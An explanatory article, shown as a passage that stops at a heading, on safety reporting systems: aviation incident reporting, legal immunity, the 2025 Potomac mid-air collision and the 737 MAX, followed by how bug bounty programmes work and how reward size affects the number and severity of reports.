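### Prosecutors, courts and doctors

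Neither the FAA's promises nor an airline's agreement with its pilots binds a prosecutor. In December 1998, in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, controllers cleared a Delta Air Lines jet for take-off while a tug was towing another aircraft across the runway. The Delta crew saw them and stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors later charged three of the controllers. The courts imposed little punishment, but Dutch controllers afterwards said incident reports had fallen by about half. Even Regulation 376/2014 leaves national criminal law in place, so a similar prosecution could happen again.

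Civil lawsuits create a different risk, because lawyers for crash victims may ask for an airline's safety reports. American judges have disagreed about whether airlines must hand them over. In 1997 a federal court in Florida, hearing claims over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, gave ASAP material a qualified privilege, which a strong enough need for the material can overcome. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky declined to recognise such a privilege and ordered Comair to produce ASAP reports after a crash at Lexington that killed 49 people.

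An employee writing a report cannot know whether a court will one day read it. Federal law restricts what the FAA may release to the public from voluntary reports, but it does not stop a judge from ordering an airline to hand over its own copies. Victims' families have a legitimate interest in seeing them, since they may show whether the airline ignored warnings. ASRS reports are safer in this respect because ASRS soon removes the names.

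Pilots are especially reluctant to disclose problems with their own health. William Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*, surveyed 3,765 pilots and found that 56% had avoided healthcare because they feared losing their medical certificate. The pilots chose whether to take part, so the true share may well be different. Still, the result fits the limits of a promise not to punish people who report. An ASAP committee that learns of a medical problem has to tell an FAA flight surgeon, and the diagnosis itself could ground the pilot even if nobody punishes them for reporting it.

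### Does immunity shield wrongdoing?

The FAA worried in 1979 that people would break rules and then escape punishment by filing a report. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general similarly warned that unclear rules left ASAP open to abuse as a kind of amnesty.

When a report is the only evidence of a mistake, the authorities lose little by forgiving the reporter, because without a promise of immunity they probably wouldn't have known there was anyone to punish. This is why an ASAP committee can accept such a report however late it arrives. Immunity could still make people less careful, but pilots already have a strong reason to avoid honest mistakes, since they are on board the aircraft.

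The objection has more force when the FAA already knows about the violation. A pilot who first hears of a problem from an inspector may still have 10 days to file with NASA and avoid a suspension. The FAA then gives up a penalty in exchange for a report it may never link to that pilot. NASA does get an explanation of what went wrong, and the five-year rule stops the same pilot from doing this repeatedly. But deliberate acts can be excluded only if someone can tell they were deliberate, and a pilot who knowingly broke a rule has a strong reason to call it a mistake.

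## Has reporting made flying safer, and why are some warnings missed?

In 1997 the FAA and the aviation industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to cut fatal accidents by 80%. Ten years later CAST reported that the fatal-accident rate in American commercial aviation had fallen by 83%, according to *About*, the history page of ASIAS, an FAA data-sharing programme. CAST then aimed to halve the remaining rate by 2025, which would bring it to about a twelfth of its original level.

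Flying had already been getting safer for decades, while much else about it changed. Jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines. Regulators tightened their rules, airlines trained crews in simulators, and investigators worked out why earlier aircraft had crashed. Large airliners gained equipment that warns of nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend.

Crashes into mountains show how hard it is to separate the effect of reporting from that of better equipment. American airlines have had to carry ground-proximity warning systems since 1974, the year TWA Flight 514 hit Mount Weather, and NASA began collecting pilots' reports two years later. *SE001*, an FAA official's report to CAST (Potter, 2006), calls a later version that warns of terrain ahead of the aircraft "a stunning success". The equipment would have made these crashes rarer even if no pilot had ever filed a report.

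The causes of safer flying also overlap. NASA's researchers used ASRS reports in their work on crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge each other's mistakes. If a co-pilot with this training stops a captain from descending too early, both the training and the reports behind it deserve some credit.

### What would isolate the effect of reporting?

Fatal airline accidents are now too rare to show whether reporting has made flying safer. Suppose a country averages two a decade, and a new reporting scheme halves that to one. If accidents happen independently, the chance of a decade without any rises from about 14% to about 37%. An accident-free decade would therefore be only weak evidence that the scheme worked.

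Researchers would need to study something more common, such as approaches flown too fast or too steeply, and count these from flight recorders rather than from reports. The New York Times found that near misses in the ASRS database had more than doubled in a decade, but it is unclear from the passage quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* whether flying had become more dangerous or people were reporting more.

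They would also need a comparison group. ASRS opened to the whole country at once, so it offers none. Airlines adopted their own programmes at different times, but those that joined early may have been more careful anyway. The suspensions of the programmes at American, Delta and Comair might offer a better test, since American's, at least, ended over a labour dispute rather than a change in safety. If flight recorders showed that dangerous approaches became more common during the suspensions and less common once the programmes resumed, that would be fairly good evidence that reporting makes flying safer, although a bitter dispute could also affect how people work.

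Nobody seems to have published such a study. The case for reporting rests mainly on individual hazards that one person reported and another removed, like the wrong altitude on the arrival chart. There have been thousands of alerts over 50 years, so some very likely prevented accidents. But nobody can say what share of the 83% fall they explain.

### Joining reports to recorders and radar

Pilots' reports are a poor record of exact heights and distances, so since 2007 the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined them with other data. Airlines contribute reports from their own programmes and recordings from their aircraft, and the FAA adds controllers' reports and radar tracks. MITRE, a non-profit contractor, removes identifying details, combines the data and looks for patterns.

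ASIAS has grown quickly. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that the number of participating airlines had risen from seven to 22. By 2024 the programme had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and could draw on radar data from over 120 million flights.

ASIAS completed its first study, on terrain warnings, in 2008. Aviation Week's *CAST Tackles New And Old Safety Problems* describes airline crews who kept receiving these warnings as they descended through the mountains towards Oakland, California. MITRE says ASIAS combined several sources of data to work out why the alerts were sounding in aircraft that were not at risk. A pilot can report that an alert seemed wrong, but checking it requires the aircraft's recorded path and a map of the ground. Needless alerts are a hazard because crews may learn to ignore them.

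In 2009 CAST adopted its first remedies based on ASIAS data, and the terrain study led to three of them. MITRE, which helps run ASIAS and has an interest in presenting it as a success, says the remedies from ASIAS studies have included new airspace procedures, redesigned avionics and extra training. Analysts could measure the effect of the three terrain remedies by comparing the number of needless alerts per thousand approaches before and after the changes. ASIAS has suitable data, but no such measurement seems to be public.

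### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

The danger was visible on a map, where Helicopter Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac at a maximum of 200 feet and aircraft landing on runway 33 crossed the river just above it. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. The gap was smaller further out over the river.

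The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers mostly relied on visual separation, in which a pilot says they can see the other aircraft and promises to avoid it. But three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they had assumed the published altitudes kept them clear of airliners.

Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, describes the last minutes before the collision in her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, up to 12 aircraft at once. He told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to runway 33, but they didn't hear that word because of poor reception. The instructor pilot said they had the traffic in sight, though five airliners were approaching in the dark. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass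 behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment, which blocked the instruction.

### How many warnings were on record?

After the crash, investigators asked everyone who might have data on close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport. They found plenty.

| Record | Period | Encounters with helicopters | Who could see the record |
|---|---|---|---|
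| Radar tracks analysed by ASIAS | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Cockpit commands to climb or descend | 2021–2024 | 78 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Pilots' reports through airline programmes | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA and ASIAS |
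| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |

The largest number includes every case in which a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which happened on 1.6% of commercial flights. Radar does not show whether the pilots could see each other, and many of these encounters were probably routine under the rules of the time. But in 85 of them, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. All 85 involved an arriving airliner.

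Some of the written reports described the hazard clearly. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had been about 300 feet below their jet on an approach along the river. Controllers had not mentioned it. The pilot suggested timing arrivals so that airliners and helicopters would not meet there. In an earlier report, a pilot approaching runway 33 swerved to avoid a helicopter about 400 feet above the ground.

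Only about one in 190 of the pilots' reports concerning the airport, and one in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory reports, described a close call with a helicopter. The investigators found these reports easily because they knew to search for helicopters, but that search was much less obvious before the crash.

A common measure of collision risk was also misleading. Cockpit equipment issued instructions to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with 21.7 nationally. The airport ranked 114th out of 257, so it looked fairly safe. But the equipment is designed not to issue these instructions close to the ground, where they would often be unnecessary. In a descending airliner they stop at about 900 feet, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Milder alerts continue at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport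 did not record them for their airline's safety programme. ASIAS had identified some risk from helicopters near two bridges, but could not detect the danger closer to the runway from these data.

### Why did nothing change?

Controllers at the airport recognised the danger. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided where the 2025 accident happened. A group of controllers who worked on helicopter safety then proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member said they gave the proposal to the tower's manager but knew of no formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of security or the continuity of government. The NTSB found no record of the proposals or a response.

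In 2022 the group made a more modest request, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office declined because it used that term for hazards on the ground and its specification for helicopter charts did not allow for hotspots. AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) reports that the FAA also turned down a regional supervisor's 2023 request to reduce traffic at the airport.

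FAA rules called for a yearly review of the helicopter routes, which should have been a chance to reconsider Route 4. The FAA could not produce any documents showing that these reviews took place.

Other organisations had only part of the evidence, or none. The airline that operated the jet, the pilots' union and the controllers' union all said their data had not revealed a heightened risk of collision. Defence policy required the Army to have a programme for monitoring how its helicopters flew, but it had none because nobody had funded it. Radar data later showed that about half of the helicopter flights along the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The battalion had no hazard reports on file about the Washington routes.

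The FAA had the most complete data but no standard definition of a close encounter. It reviewed individual events that its software flagged as risky, but did not routinely count how often aircraft came close at the same place. In 2022 it introduced a process for studying such patterns, then withdrew it for revision after three months.

This sort of hazard is easy to miss when reviewers look at events one at a time. If a helicopter pilot sees a jet and avoids it, a reviewer can reasonably conclude that visual separation worked, but a reviewer who sees this happen twice a month at the same bend in the river should wonder what will happen when a pilot looks at the wrong jet. Charles Billings of ASRS, quoted by Hooey, valued incident reports for their narratives rather than their numbers, but in Washington it also took a count of radar encounters to show that the narratives were part of a pattern.

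The controllers' proposals failed because the people who understood the danger could not change the route, and those who could did not have to give a reasoned answer. More reports might have helped a little, but the proposals did not fail for lack of evidence. In its finding of probable cause, quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the board blamed the FAA for where it put the route, for not regularly reviewing the routes and data, and for not acting on recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation to keep traffic moving.

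### What the FAA has changed since

The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the crash. In March 2025 it removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts, and by January 2026 it had decided to remove the whole route. It also added cautionary areas to the chart marking places with heavy helicopter and airliner traffic, similar to the hotspots it had refused to add a few years earlier.

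It cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised the limit to 30 in January 2026 after a safety assessment and the addition of tower staff. In May 2026 it said it had stopped using visual separation between helicopters and airliners near congested airports, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). Controllers now have to use radar to keep these aircraft a set distance apart.

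The FAA has been slower to change how it finds such hazards. In April 2025 it published an analysis of helicopter routes at other American airports but left Washington for a separate review. In January 2026 the NTSB believed that review was still unfinished. A review by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in November 2026 that some of the weaknesses in the safety system remained. It recommended that Congress require a public assessment of the Washington airport's safety and capacity before allowing more flights.

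### What Boeing's pilots knew about the 737 MAX

In Washington the warnings were spread across many organisations, but with the 737 MAX the most important information was inside Boeing. The company had added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

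Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS would operate only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, but later extended it to low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of this change in 2016 and concealed it from the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The group left MCAS out of its report on the aircraft, so American airlines' manuals and training materials lacked information about it. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud, and prosecutors never charged the other.

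Pilots could hardly report a flaw in software they had never heard of, but they could report its effects. In one crucial case, that report was incomplete. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. They regained control by switching off the electric motor that was moving the tail's stabiliser, and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log mentioned faulty instrument readings but left out this remedy. The aircraft took off the next morning with another crew.

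A fuller log entry might well have kept the aircraft on the ground. But the hazard existed in every 737 MAX, and Boeing could have explained it to every crew before any of them encountered it. A voluntary reporting scheme for pilots does little about a manufacturer that withholds information. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input.

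### What an independent investigator adds

The NTSB examines far fewer events than ASRS but in much more depth, then publishes its findings and names the organisations responsible. Congress requires it to determine the probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States. It does not regulate flying, so it can criticise the FAA without having to defend its own past decisions.

The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, but it also depends on help from the organisations it investigates. Under its party system, it invites companies and other bodies with relevant expertise to take part, which it says lets it handle about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. An aircraft's manufacturer usually understands the machine best, but it also has a strong interest in the board's conclusions. The parties therefore help gather facts, while the board's staff write the analysis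 and its members decide the probable cause. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives the parties somewhat less reason to be guarded.

The NTSB has much weaker access to data that could warn of future accidents. Under a 2012 agreement, it can ask ASIAS only for information related to specific American airline accidents. ASIAS's executive board must approve each request, and the NTSB needs its permission to publish what it receives. Some restriction is reasonable because airlines might share less if an outside investigator could search their data freely. But under this agreement, the NTSB could not use ASIAS to look for a pattern over the Potomac until after a fatal accident there. Giving the NTSB regular totals by location, without naming airlines or crews, would seem to pose very little risk to confidentiality.

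The NTSB also cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. After two mid-air collisions in 2015, it asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to use the accidents as examples in training controllers. The companies did, but the FAA offered other training instead. After more than six years, the NTSB closed the recommendation and classed the FAA's response as unacceptable. The FAA said it had taught controllers a method for managing threats and errors, but when the NTSB later interviewed controllers at Reagan National, none recognised the method's name.

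The NTSB and the FAA have disagreed for longer about ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them to pilots. In 2008 the NTSB told the FAA that requiring it would make flying safer, especially near airports. In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to start writing a rule, then repealed the order in 2018. The FAA rejected narrower NTSB recommendations on the equipment in 2023 and again in November 2024, less than three months before the collision. In the NTSB's simulation of the accident, the equipment first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 20 seconds for the real crew.

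Following a recommendation can also create a new hazard. After an airliner and a helicopter almost collided at the same airport in the 1980s, the NTSB recommended a helicopter chart for Washington, which the FAA published in 1986. The chart gave helicopters predictable paths, but one of them, Route 4, was itself hazardous.

The NTSB persuades mainly through publicity. It made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision, 33 of them to the FAA, and it publicly grades the responses. By September 2026, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including its position on requiring ADS-B In, according to the news report *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026). Congress can turn a recommendation into law, but the Senate and the House passed different bills. WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026) reports that members left for their August recess without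 agreeing on a final version.

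## How does a bug bounty work, and does paying more find more flaws?

Pilots report hazards in a system they work in, but the person who finds a flaw in software often has no connection with the company that made it. That person loses nothing by keeping quiet, so a bug bounty offers them money to report the flaw. Companies most want to hear about vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to steal data or take over a machine.

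Netscape offered an early bug bounty in October 1995, for bugs in a test version of its Navigator web browser. Mozilla, which grew out of Netscape and makes the Firefox browser, began paying for vulnerabilities in 2004, and Google followed in 2010. Platforms then appeared that help companies design bounties and deal with the people who hunt for flaws. HackerOne, one of the largest, opened in December 2013. The Pentagon announced its first bounty on 2 March 2016. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) thought in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that this might set a precedent, because the Pentagon was so wary of outsiders. Sridhar and Ng (2021) report in *Hacking for good* that hunters had earned $100 million through HackerOne by May 2020, about half of it in the previous year.

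### One report, from rules to repair

Suppose someone changes a number in a YouTube web address and sees another user's personal information. Before reporting the flaw to Google, which owns YouTube, they can look up the maximum reward. Google runs separate programmes for Chrome, Android, its cloud services and other products, and publishes the rules and a table of maximum rewards for each. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a July 2024 table that offered up to $13,337 for this kind of flaw on YouTube. The same flaw could earn $31,337 on one of Google's most sensitive sites, but only $500 on a minor site that Google had acquired.

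The hunter submits a report that explains what an attacker could do and lists the steps for reproducing the flaw. Google then begins triage, which means checking whether the report is valid, whether it is a duplicate and how severe the flaw is before anyone works on a fix. A security engineer tries to repeat the steps, and this stage can last a couple of weeks. Most reports don't get past triage. The product may be working as intended, the danger may be small enough for Google to accept, or Google's own staff may already have found the flaw. If another outsider reported it first, Google closes the new report as a duplicate.

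When the engineer accepts a report, they file a bug with the team responsible for the product. Google's reviewers rate the severity of an attack as critical, high, medium or low. Many other companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores severity from 0 to 10. A panel then votes on the report, usually within two or three weeks. It can pay less than the maximum if the attack works only in unusual conditions, and more if the report is especially good. It can still decide that the flaw is outside the rules.

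The product team has to write the repair. Google marks the report as fixed once a security engineer has checked that the repair works, and invites the hunter to check it too.

### Who may take part

Anyone may report to a public programme, while a private one accepts reports only from hunters it has invited, for their skills or because they meet another condition, such as being based in the United States for a Pentagon programme. Sridhar and Ng say that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters on average but receive about ten times as many invalid reports, all of which someone has to read. Most companies on HackerOne therefore start with a private programme and open it to everyone later if they are satisfied. In the latest figures Sridhar and Ng had, 79% of the platform's programmes were private.

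Some companies also invite hunters to short events. At one that Google held in Sunnyvale, California, in June 2025, hunters filed 130 reports about its cloud products and earned $1.6 million, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is about $12,300 per report, far more than an ordinary report earns, but Google often aims these events at its best hunters.

Instead of paying bounties, a company can publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders can report a flaw without fear of being sued. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top hunters, nearly a quarter said they had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no such policy and they feared legal trouble. A bounty of a few hundred dollars would not make up for the risk of a lawsuit, so a promise not to sue may matter more to these hunters than the money. By HackerOne's count, which Sridhar and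 Ng cite, 93% of the Forbes Global 2000 had no disclosure policy.

### Why many hunters help

A company could hire one good tester instead of inviting a crowd. The case for the crowd is that different people miss different things.

Suppose that n hunters look for the same flaw, that each has a chance p of finding it, and that whether one succeeds tells us nothing about whether another will. All of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

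1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the company pays a bounty B to one finder only, each hunter can expect on average

B × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / n.

With a bounty of $10,000 and a 10% chance for each hunter, the results are as follows.

| Hunters (n) | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Average expected pay per hunter | Company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 41% | $819 | $4,095 |
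| 20 | 88% | $439 | $8,784 |
| 50 | 99% | $199 | $9,948 |

Each extra hunter benefits the company, at least until the cost of reading reports outweighs the gain, and the company never pays more than $10,000. But each hunter can expect to earn less as more join. The twentieth hunter raises the chance of discovery by only 1.4 percentage points, which is worth about $135 at the bounty price, but can expect to earn $439. Most of that money would otherwise have gone to one of the other nineteen hunters.

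The assumption of independence matters a lot. If all twenty hunters ran the same scanning program and did nothing else, they would find the same flaws, and the chance of discovery would stay near 10%. Maillart and colleagues found some support for the idea that hunters differ. They collected data on the rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Each hunter found a limited number of flaws in a programme, but a programme with twice as many hunters had a little more than twice as many finds. The extra hunters may not have caused the extra finds, since people also flock to programmes where flaws are plentiful.

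Hunters also differ widely in how many flaws they find. In data from HackerOne and Facebook, the 7% of participants with ten or more finds earned 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties (39%), according to *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), an article by the security company Trail of Bits. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws any one hunter will find. Adding weaker hunters can still help, even when one hunter is much better than the rest. If one hunter has a 60% chance of finding a flaw and nineteen others have 5% each, adding the nineteen raises the chance that someone finds it from 60% to 85%.

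### Are outsiders cheaper than staff?

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 reports on Firefox. These reports accounted for 28% of the fixed vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

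Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 for each confirmed vulnerability in Firefox. Google paid $500 or $1,000 for most flaws in Chrome but up to $10,000 for serious ones, so it got over twice as many reports for about the same money. Perhaps the chance of a large reward attracted people who mostly received small ones. The reports were not all of equal value, however, because Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to how the two browsers were built.

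The researchers then compared the bounties with salaries. They estimated that a developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day, counting a $100,000 salary and 50% overheads. Chrome's programme cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. For roughly the price of one employee, Google had paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal researcher had found 263.

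This is a good result for the bounty, since a typical employee would have found fewer flaws than the best one. But the daily cost seems to cover only the rewards, and Google also had to pay engineers to check the reports. A later study of public programmes on two platforms, described by Sridhar and Ng, put the average cost of a programme at $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two software engineers in Britain. That figure also leaves out the work of sifting reports, as well as platform fees.

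Bounties are cheap partly because hunters who search and find nothing go unpaid. The typical recipient in both browser programmes had earned a single reward, and few people could have lived on the income. Google and Mozilla each hired at least three of their most successful hunters. Maillart and colleagues warn against treating a bounty mainly as a way to recruit, because hunters who don't expect a job may lose interest and the company still needs people who think differently from its staff.

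The comparison may also not apply to other products. Chrome and Firefox are famous, so many people want to find flaws in them, and Finifter and colleagues expected bounties to work less well for obscure software.

### Does a higher price bring more reports?

Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Sridhar and Ng estimated one from HackerOne's records, which covered over 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020. (Ng worked for HackerOne.) At the median it was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a company that raised its bounties by 10% could expect only 1–2% more valid reports. By their estimates, doubling the bounty would add roughly half a report a month to a programme that typically received four. They concluded that money is not the main motive for most hunters, who may also want experience,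 a reputation or to help.

However, Sridhar and Ng had no reliable data on severity, so they counted a trivial flaw and a disastrous one as one report each. A company that raises its rewards might receive fewer trivial reports and more serious ones without any change in the total. They accept that this probably makes their estimate too low.

Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised its top reward for flaws in its websites and online services from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the rewards for its least important products unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. After removing duplicates, they studied 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 487 hunters.

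| Kind of vulnerability | Found per month before | Found per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.3 |
| Most sensitive targets | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 124% | 7.2 |

For all vulnerabilities together, the elasticity is almost the same as the upper end of Sridhar and Ng's range. The response was much stronger for the most sensitive targets, such as sites where a flaw could have global impact. Hunters went from finding about one flaw in these targets every three months to finding more than three a month.

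Google's figures leave it unclear whether the higher rewards caused the rise in the total, because in October 2024 Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products, with some publicity. When Wang and colleagues removed the cloud vulnerabilities, the total no longer rose, but this discarded nearly half of the data. The rise for sensitive targets and exceptional reports remained, and two Google programmes with unchanged rewards saw no significant rise. The higher rewards therefore probably had some effect on the most valuable reports.

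The size of that effect is very uncertain. The elasticity of 7.2 is based on about six finds before the change and twenty after it, and the researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. Google changed the categories in its reward table at the same time, so some of the increase could have come from reviewers sorting flaws differently. The average payment is also an imperfect measure of price, because it rises whenever hunters send in better finds. It rose by 76% in the two programmes whose rewards didn't change.

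The number of first-time hunters each month stayed about the same, but a small group of newcomers was unusually productive, and existing hunters found more flaws in sensitive targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that some hunters come across a flaw while using a product and will report it for any reasonable sum, while professionals go where the pay is best. HackerOne's programme managers also told Sridhar and Ng that beginners hardly respond to price but the best hunters do.

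The many-hunters model suggests another reason why higher bounties increase the total number of finds only a little but increase the hardest finds a lot. Suppose each hunter spends $500 worth of time searching, and hunters join until one more would push the average expected pay below $500. If each hunter has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, a $10,000 bounty attracts 16 hunters, and the chance of discovery is 81%. Doubling the bounty attracts 39 hunters but raises the chance only to 98%, an elasticity of about 0.2, because somebody would probably have found the flaw anyway.

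If each hunter has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, nobody looks for it when the bounty is below $50,000, because even a lone hunter would expect to lose money. At $100,000, the search is worthwhile for 159 hunters, and there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them finds the flaw. The numbers are invented and real hunters don't calculate like this, but a company that wants to find difficult flaws may find almost no more of them after a small increase in the bounty and many more after a large one.

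### Do programmes take hunters from each other?

Google raised its rewards while its main competitors did not, so some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on what the hunters did elsewhere. If every company had tripled its top reward at once, each would probably have gained less than Google did.

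Maillart and colleagues found signs of this kind of competition. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined, with a programme ten times as old producing them at about 40% of the rate. Later flaws paid more on average, but a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell faster than the rewards rose. Hunters who spread their work over many programmes did better. In the researchers' basic estimate, each programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

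Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of new programmes. They criticised the earlier estimate because companies might join HackerOne when existing programmes were receiving many reports. That is a real weakness, but it would make new launches coincide with more reports elsewhere, so the earlier estimate would understate competition between programmes.

A better explanation may be that Sridhar and Ng's data included private programmes, whose invited hunters are less likely to leave. HackerOne had also been recruiting more hunters as it grew. Sridhar and Ng's estimate was also too imprecise to rule out each new programme taking about a fifth of a report a month from an existing one, which would add up if many opened at once. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

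The studies agree that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. In Sridhar and Ng's data, a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, other things equal. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing hunters' attention to major new releases, perhaps with temporarily higher rewards, because new code brings new flaws.

### What Google pays now

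Google paid $17.1 million to 747 bug hunters in 2025, compared with $11.8 million to 660 in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. In 2015 it paid just over $2 million to more than 300 people, according to Fortune's *Here's how much Google paid out to security researchers last year* (2016). The average per person therefore rose from at most about $6,700 in 2015 to about $22,900 in 2025.

The average reward is a poor guide to what a typical hunter earns, because a few rewards are very large. In 2025 Google paid $250,000 each for attacks that broke out of the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* puts the total since the programme began at $81.6 million, more than a fifth of it paid in 2025.

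These spending totals would have grown even if hunters had found the same number of flaws every year, because Google raised its rewards. It also added new programmes, including one for AI products.

Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main study in 2024, before AI tools for finding flaws and writing reports became common. People have since used these tools to flood some programmes with worthless reports, but the tools also make real flaws easier to find.

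When anyone can easily generate reports of suspected flaws, a company has reason to pay less for an unconfirmed report and more for one that helps its engineers fix the flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes Google's recent changes to its Android and Chrome rewards as an early sign of how companies may respond. The elasticities from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of raising rewards now.

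### What a quiet programme means

A company that receives no reports may have sound software, or nobody may have looked very hard. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of containing a certain flaw, and its bounty has produced no reports. If twenty hunters searched, each with a 10% chance of finding the flaw if it was there, the chance that the product contains it falls to about 11%. If only one hunter searched, it falls to about 47%. If twenty hunters searched but the flaw was so obscure that each had only a 1% chance of finding it, it falls to about 45%, so the lack of reports is little reassurance even though many people looked.

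The company usually can't do this calculation, because it sees the reports but not the people who searched and found nothing. ASRS has a similar problem, because nobody knows what share of events pilots report.

Differences between industries are hard to interpret for the same reason. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in their comparison group. Banks may have better security, or hunters may be selling more of the banks' flaws to criminals instead of reporting them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has suggested that some hunters do this when criminals pay more than the bounty, and stolen bank accounts are easier to turn into money than stolen social media passwords.

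A large number of reports can also be misleading. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, argues that a report's value depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts did. The study uses rediscovery, where different people find the same flaw, to estimate how hard flaws are to find. If three hunters report the same flaw separately, an attacker could probably find it too. The second and third reports therefore help the company judge how urgent the repair is, even though it normally pays only for the first.

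## What goes wrong when outsiders are paid for flaws?

A company that offers money for flaws also attracts reports from people who have not found one, and its engineers have to read them all. If each report takes t hours to check and a share v is valid, engineers spend t/v hours checking for each valid report. At two hours a report, that is 10 hours when 20% are valid and 40 hours when 5% are. Writing a bad report used to take some effort. Now a language model can write a long, convincing one in a minute, but somebody still has to spend hours showing that it is wrong.

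### Why curl stopped paying

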